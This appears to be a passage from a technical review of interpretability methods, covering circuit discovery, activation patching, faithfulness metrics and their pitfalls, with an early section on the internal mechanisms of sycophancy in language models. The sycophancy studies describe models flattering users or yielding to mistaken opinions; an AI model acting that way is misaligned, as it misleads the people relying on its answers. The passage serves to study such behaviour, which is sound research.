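To measure how much the direction contributes to sycophancy when the model isn't steered, the researchers stored a sycophantic answer and a normal one to each question. They measured how strongly the model preferred the sycophantic answer under a sycophantic instruction and under the opposite instruction. In the sycophantic run, they replaced parts of the layer-20 state at each response token with values from the opposite run. Replacing only the coordinate along the direction removed 29.73% of the instruction's effect, replacing everything else removed 48.51%, and replacing the whole state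 removed 80.80%.

These percentages come from separate experiments, so they don't have to add up. The first two sum to 78.24%, close to the effect of replacing the whole state, so their interaction is small on average. 30% is a large contribution for one of 3,584 dimensions, but most of the effect doesn't pass through it. The researchers replaced the state only at the response tokens, so the remaining fifth probably comes from later heads that attend directly to the instruction.

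A search based on the two instructions, without steering, also found a broad circuit. Its faithfulness was only 16.9% with 9,776 edges, but 76.8% with 99,979. With the larger circuit, the model scored 75.07 for sycophancy, compared with 80.53 normally. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn against comparing edge counts between circuits with different boundaries, and this one covers the whole model while the steering circuit starts at layer 20. Still, the steering circuit clearly doesn't account for everything the instruction changes. Ablating just 50 edges from another search lowered the score from 80.19 to 45.87, though those edges recovered only 8.7% of the difference in the coordinate. Edges can therefore strongly affect sycophancy while contributing little to its direction.

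Other studies also find compact representations alongside computations spread across many components. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), ablating the most important heads for the most specialised of three forms of sycophancy disrupted less than 5% of the layer's effect. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a hidden state, which they could edit by changing one or two directions. Ablating a single attention edge removed 94% of the edit's effect in one version of the task, but no single component accounted for more than 24% in the other.

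The study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covers only that model, and EAP-IG returns one high-scoring circuit though there may be several. The behavioural test of the circuit for sycophancy without steering has no random control of equal size. A model that follows an instruction to flatter may also work differently from one that gives in to a user's mistaken opinion.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama, Mistral and Gemma models respond to users' mistaken opinions. It found early heads that carry the user's stated opinion and later heads that retrieve the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the final token's residual stream began to restore the right answer around layer 12, while answer retrieval began only at layer 17. Ablating the early heads made the model much less sycophantic with little loss of accuracy. These experiments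 patch whole sites, so their results are consistent with a path from the opinion heads to the retrieval heads but don't isolate it.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested a path of this kind. Patching three early heads that attend to a suggested answer reversed 17 of the 76 cases in which the suggestion had changed the model's choice. As a control, the researchers patched three random heads from nearby layers, which reversed 10 cases, but only 3 when they froze a group of heads that write the answer. The random heads' effects therefore also pass mostly through the writing heads, so the path is not specific to the early heads.

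### Two-step questions in a workspace model

Answering a question like "Where is the football?" can require two steps, finding out who has the football and then where that person is. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) used such questions to test an idea from Global Workspace Theory, a theory of consciousness which holds that information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. They tested only the functional part of the idea, that the receiving process combines the message with its own knowledge rather than passing on an answer the sender has already worked out.

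The two-step reasoning case study uses a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that communicate only through a shared workspace. One module can look up who holds each object. Another can look up where each person is, and it also answers the football question. The workspace has no direct connection to the output. Training supervised only the final answers, so the modules had to learn what to send.

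In the first input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers ran the model on the first input but replaced the sender's message with the one from the second. The answer is "room" if the receiver doesn't use the message, "kitchen" if it passes on an answer the sender has already computed, and "hospital" if the message identifies Bill and the receiver retrieves his location from its own memory.

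With the replacement, the four trained models together gave the third kind of answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2%), compared with 0.4% without it. Because the three accounts predict different answers, this result shows that the receiver combines the message with its own knowledge, even though the patching was only site-level.

It doesn't show how the message acts inside the receiver. The message can change the queries that the receiver uses to search its memory, or it can enter the receiver's internal state directly. To separate these paths, He and Wu set the message and the queries independently:

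| Message | Receiver's final queries | Answers that combine both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.4% |
| Replaced | Caused by the replacement | 97.2% |
| Replaced | Original | 0.4% |
| Original | Caused by the replacement | 97.2% |

In the third row, the message has its new value on the direct path and its old value on the path through the queries. A path-specific effect requires this kind of combination. Restoring the original queries brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing the new queries without the new message reproduced the replacement's effect, also in 2,047 cases. Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93% to 97% of the replacement's effect in place. The message therefore acts by changing what the receiver looks up.

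A control experiment shows why the choice of replacement matters. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. For one, they randomised the receiver's records so that only the sender could work out the answer. Both models answered nearly every question correctly and failed without the workspace. An ordinary patch changed the output in all 512 cases for both models. It could not distinguish them, because passing on the answer and combining the facts predict the same word under that patch. In the three-answer test on the same cases, the first model gave the sender's answer every time and the second gave the combined answer every time.

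He and Wu found a limit of the query test by adding a second connection between the modules. Restoring the queries also cancelled nearly all the effects of messages sent by that connection, because both routes lead into the same memory search. So the test shows where the receiver uses the information but not which route delivered it. Patching the two routes separately showed that they split the effect roughly 48 to 52 in one model and 64 to 36 in another. Ablation would not have revealed the workspace's role, because setting the workspace to zero reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512.

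These models were unusually easy to test because their designers limited the possible routes. The same approach worked less completely in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer. The model first answered a question with a name and then looked up that name in a table of codes. Replacing the residual stream at the name in layer 4 raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The replacement changed the output in 72 cases. In 70 of them, restoring the original attention weights at the answer position in layers 20 to 27 undid the change, and installing the new weights alone reproduced it. Random changes to the weights passed both tests in 2 cases. The effect therefore runs mainly through where heads attend, whereas refusal steering runs mainly through what they copy. Because the model wrote the intermediate name itself, the experiment doesn't test two-step reasoning that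 stays inside the network.

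## How results depend on the choice of counterfactual, metric and sample

A patching experiment can detect only information that differs between the two prompts, because the patch replaces anything they share with an identical copy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrated this with the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small usually continues with another number, and seems to produce round numbers and numbers somewhat larger than N most often.

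The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from either a run with random noise added to the number's embedding or a run with a different number. Without any replacement, the next token is a number 88.1% of the time.

| Heads replaced | Chance of a number: noise | Chance of a number: other number | KL divergence: noise | KL divergence: other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
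| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 2.328 | 3.108 |

Noise in head 5.6 or 6.1 makes the model less likely to predict a number, while swapping in a different number has almost no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that these heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. The original and counterfactual prompts both have a number there, so the swap preserves that signal.

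The last row shows the same thing on a larger scale. Patching every head from a prompt with a different number leaves the model as likely as before to continue with a number, but changes its predictions more than noise does. The model now predicts numbers that suit the other prompt. The heads therefore carry both the fact that N is a number and its value, and the choice of counterfactual determines which of the two the experiment measures.

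When the counterfactuals were other numbers, keeping only heads 8.8 and 9.1 clean recovered 72.8% of the effect, and keeping eight heads clean recovered 98.0%. These small sets explain how the model chooses among numbers, but not why it expects a number at all. Using noise as the counterfactual gives a longer list of heads, some of which may appear only because the noisy embedding is unlike anything the model normally receives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that, without knowing the true mechanism, they can't tell which list describes it better.

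Researchers also choose how strong the noise is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the strength from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits changed with it.

The metric can also exclude part of a mechanism. Suppose each prompt names two animals and asks which is bigger or which is smaller, and a component always adds 1 to the logit of "dog" because it is a common word. This helps when "dog" is the right answer and hurts when it is the wrong one. If the researcher averages the loss over both kinds of prompt before comparing models, the component's contribution cancels and it counts as unimportant. Averaging is useful for finding where the model stores facts about animals, but it can also hide errors in a hypothesis, as it did in causal scrubbing.

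### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces. Let M(clean) and M(cf) be the full model's scores on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and let M(circuit) be its score on the clean prompt when everything outside the circuit has counterfactual values. Then

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(cf)) / (M(clean) − M(cf))

If the score is 3 for the circuit, 0 for the counterfactual prompt and 4 for the clean prompt, the faithfulness is 75%. Wang and colleagues left out the counterfactual score, M(cf), which should average about zero when the counterfactual prompt uses three unrelated names, and reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit.

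Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a circuit's faithfulness score depends strongly on the measurement procedure. Researchers must choose how finely to divide the model, whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement values to use, which token positions to include, whether to noise or denoise, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven published studies they compared made the same choices.

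They then retested the IOI circuit. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised its score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Replacing activations at every token, rather than only at the positions the circuit leaves out, also lowered the score. The combination closest to the original diagram, with edges at specific token positions, had a median score well above 100%, so the omitted edges normally work against the right answer. Variengien's causal scrubbing test had scored the same circuit at 50% or less.

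Even the order of averaging affects the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.

| Method | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Average the logit differences, then divide | 2 / 2.25 | 89% |
| Divide for each prompt, then average | (75% + 200%) / 2 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before dividing the circuit's result by the model's. When Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt and then averaged, the IOI circuit's score rose considerably. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

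*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) offers a less worrying explanation for the extreme values. Faithfulness is the circuit's behaviour divided by the full model's, which is close to zero on some prompts. If the model prefers the right verb by a probability of only 0.001 and the circuit prefers it by 0.081, the faithfulness is 8,100%, although the two differ by 0.08. In the paper's data, the worst scores usually came from prompts where the model had little preference, while the difference between circuit and model before division tended to be larger on prompts where the model had a strong preference. This explains the outliers well, but it is less convincing for the middle half of the IOI prompts, whose scores also spread over as much as 50 percentage points. Averaging before dividing avoids the small denominators but hides this spread, so a study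 should report both the average and the distribution.

Some disagreements about faithfulness are about what the task includes. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny compiled transformers, including one that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge into this model's attention head carries only token positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling this edge changes nothing, while setting it to zero destroys information the head needs. Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer, even when their algorithms resampled activations. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the resampling, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly, so ACDC's earlier poor results with resampling came from the mismatched reference circuit rather than the search algorithm.

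### Necessity, minimality and random circuits

A faithful circuit can still leave a working alternative outside it or contain useless edges, so two further criteria address these problems. A circuit is necessary if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, and minimal if it contains no edge whose removal leaves its performance unchanged. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned strict versions of faithfulness, necessity and minimality into statistical tests. They applied them to two compiled circuits and to four previously found in trained models, for induction, IOI, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation.

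| Test | A circuit passes unless there is good evidence against this claim | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to its original scores | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Every edge matters more than most randomly added edges | Both compiled circuits, induction, documentation |

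For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change in score. They repeated this thousands of times to measure how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. The circuits for IOI and later years failed all three tests. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the later-year circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

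These tests are strict. For example, a circuit that is only slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data don't contradict the claim, which is weak evidence when the dataset is small. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

They also compared the circuits with 100 random ones, built from random routes between input and output. The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Even at that size, a random circuit usually omits something important, so this is good evidence that the published circuits contain edges the model relies on, although they are neither exact nor minimal.

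The necessity results were harder to interpret. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. But on the IOI and later-years tasks, giving counterfactual values to the whole model did less damage than giving them only to the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern with the 26 IOI heads. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation, so a large drop after removing a circuit partly reflects the replacement values.

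### New samples and new wording

A circuit search estimates each edge's importance from a limited number of prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured how much this importance varies across prompts by patching every edge exactly in GPT-2 small. For a typical edge, the standard deviation was about half the mean. When they used EAP, which approximates patching linearly, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to importance that already varies.

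They then repeated whole EAP-IG searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Shared edges, if the circuits are equal in size | Average circuit error |
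|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 72% | 0.440 |
| New dataset from a related distribution | 0.790 | 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its Jaccard index averages at least 0.8 over 100 or more resampled datasets. The average of 0.561 is well below that. They take the higher values for new datasets and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. That conclusion is doubtful, because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks. Changing the distribution should also disturb a circuit at least as much as resampling does, unless the datasets differ in some other way, such as size.

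Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that circuits depend on a prompt's wording. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared edges across groups. Circuits also differed between templates for IOI and the later-year task, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

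The two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a dataset before selecting a circuit, and an average over several templates can stay stable even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit. The results for single prompts are more worrying for anyone who wants to control a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and found that it encouraged singular verbs in another. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a circuit found on a few templates may not apply to others.

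Researchers can reduce some of the instability by changing the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, which can give the wrong score if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose an activation rises by 1 while the gradient is 4, and then by 9 while the gradient is 0. The output rises by 4, but EAP-IG gives 10 × 2 = 20. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by the change during that step, which gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 4. Across four models, when the prompts changed, circuits from this method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

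*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that works with any search method. It repeats the search on many copies of the dataset, each with random examples deleted, and classifies a component only if the results are consistent enough across copies. The classification provably stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. This protects against unlucky samples, but not against a poor choice of counterfactual, which would affect every copy.

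### States that no input produces

Patching one path gives a component some values from the clean prompt and some from the counterfactual one, and this combination may be abnormal even if each value is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose natural values fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from its centre. They prove that some swap of this kind leaves the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the swapped activations.

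They also measured the problem in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions. All three produced states further from natural ones than ordinary variation would explain. They did not test path patching, but it mixes values in the same way.

Such a state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later components. It can mislead if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose p and q reach a neuron by different paths, both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and the neuron outputs max(0, p − q). The neuron outputs 0 on both prompts, but patching only the path that carries q makes it output 1. This correctly shows that q keeps the neuron off in the clean run, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the neuron produces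 the clean behaviour. Grant and colleagues also stress that whether an unusual state does harm depends on the claim being made.

Tests can also miss the damage if they don't cover the right contexts. In another of their small networks, a patch changes the answer from B to A, as intended, but also activates a silent neuron, which makes the network more sensitive to a separate context signal. When that signal is between 0.75 and 1, the patched network answers C, which it would never do on natural inputs with the same signal level.

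Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions that represent a variable by training on swaps. They add a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training set. They acknowledge that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. The method also needs a hypothesis about which variable each state represents, so it can't be applied directly to a search over thousands of edges.

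Learned directions have a particular weakness, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023 as an interpretability illusion. Suppose activation u is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, but no later component uses it. Activation w does affect the output, but it is 0 on every natural input. Patching either one alone does nothing. Now patch along the diagonal between them, which means replacing (u + w)/2 in both activations with its counterfactual value:

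(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5)

The patch changes w to −0.5, which changes the output. The diagonal direction therefore appears to carry the model's signal, although the model never uses u, and w never varies without the patch. A method such as DAS can find the diagonal because it searches for directions that have an effect. The average difference between the two prompts is (1, 0), and patching along that direction has no effect here.

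In a 2024 reply, Atticus Geiger and several colleagues objected that some intuitively correct explanations also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the reported examples came from the way Makelov's group trained and evaluated its directions. A researcher can check a particular direction by removing the part that later layers ignore and patching what remains. In the example, only w would remain, and the effect would vanish.

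### Different circuits with the same score

Even with better samples and realistic states, more than one explanation may fit the results. Méloux and colleagues call a circuit non-identifiable if even unlimited data of the same kind could not determine it uniquely. Unstable results can be a sign of non-identifiability, but they do not prove it, because noise can also cause them.

In the instruction-tuned Llama model, three settings for the later-year task gave circuits of 10, 17 and 28 edges. The largest had an error of 0.19 and the other two 0.20. The reported overlaps imply that the largest circuit shares only three edges with the smallest and four with the other. The errors are too close to favour any of the three, though this could also mean that the test is insensitive. On IOI, five of the seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with an error of 0.69. These five agreed with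 the model on fewer than a third of the prompts, which is too few to call any of them a good explanation. The two IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are stronger evidence that different circuits can perform equally well, because both gave the right name every time while sharing fewer than a tenth of their edges.

If both circuits already pass, more prompts of the same kind won't help the researcher choose between them. The researcher needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. For example, He and Wu chose replacement messages so that passing on an answer would produce different words from working one out.

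### Controls in a well-designed study

The prompts used to test a circuit should be separate from those used to find it. A search keeps the edges with the largest measured effects, and some of these are large by chance, so testing on the same prompts makes the result look better than it is. Wu and colleagues' findings suggest that the test prompts should also include templates that were not used in the search.

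Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows how much of its score comes from the number of edges alone. The random circuits should consist of complete routes from input to output, as Shi and colleagues' did, because disconnected edges carry no information from input to output and so make a weak baseline. Testing both noising and denoising helps to reveal interactions, and using several counterfactuals shows which conclusions depend on a single contrast. For the number prompts, these would include at least one that replaces the number with another number and one that replaces it with an ordinary word.

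He and Wu also used controls for the patching procedure itself. They replaced a message with its own copy, and they replaced a message that the model sends too late for any module to use. Neither patch should change the answer, so a change would point to a mistake in the experiment. Before relying on their three-answer test, they tried it on four small networks built either to pass on an answer or to combine facts, and it gave the correct result in all 4,096 cases. They chose the test cases and metrics for their main models before evaluating those models, so they could not pick whichever metric gave the best result.

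Checking stability can take little compute. If a method scores each edge separately and the researcher stores the scores for every prompt, resampling only requires averaging the stored scores again, without rerunning the model. With ACDC, the researcher would have to repeat the whole search for each new sample.
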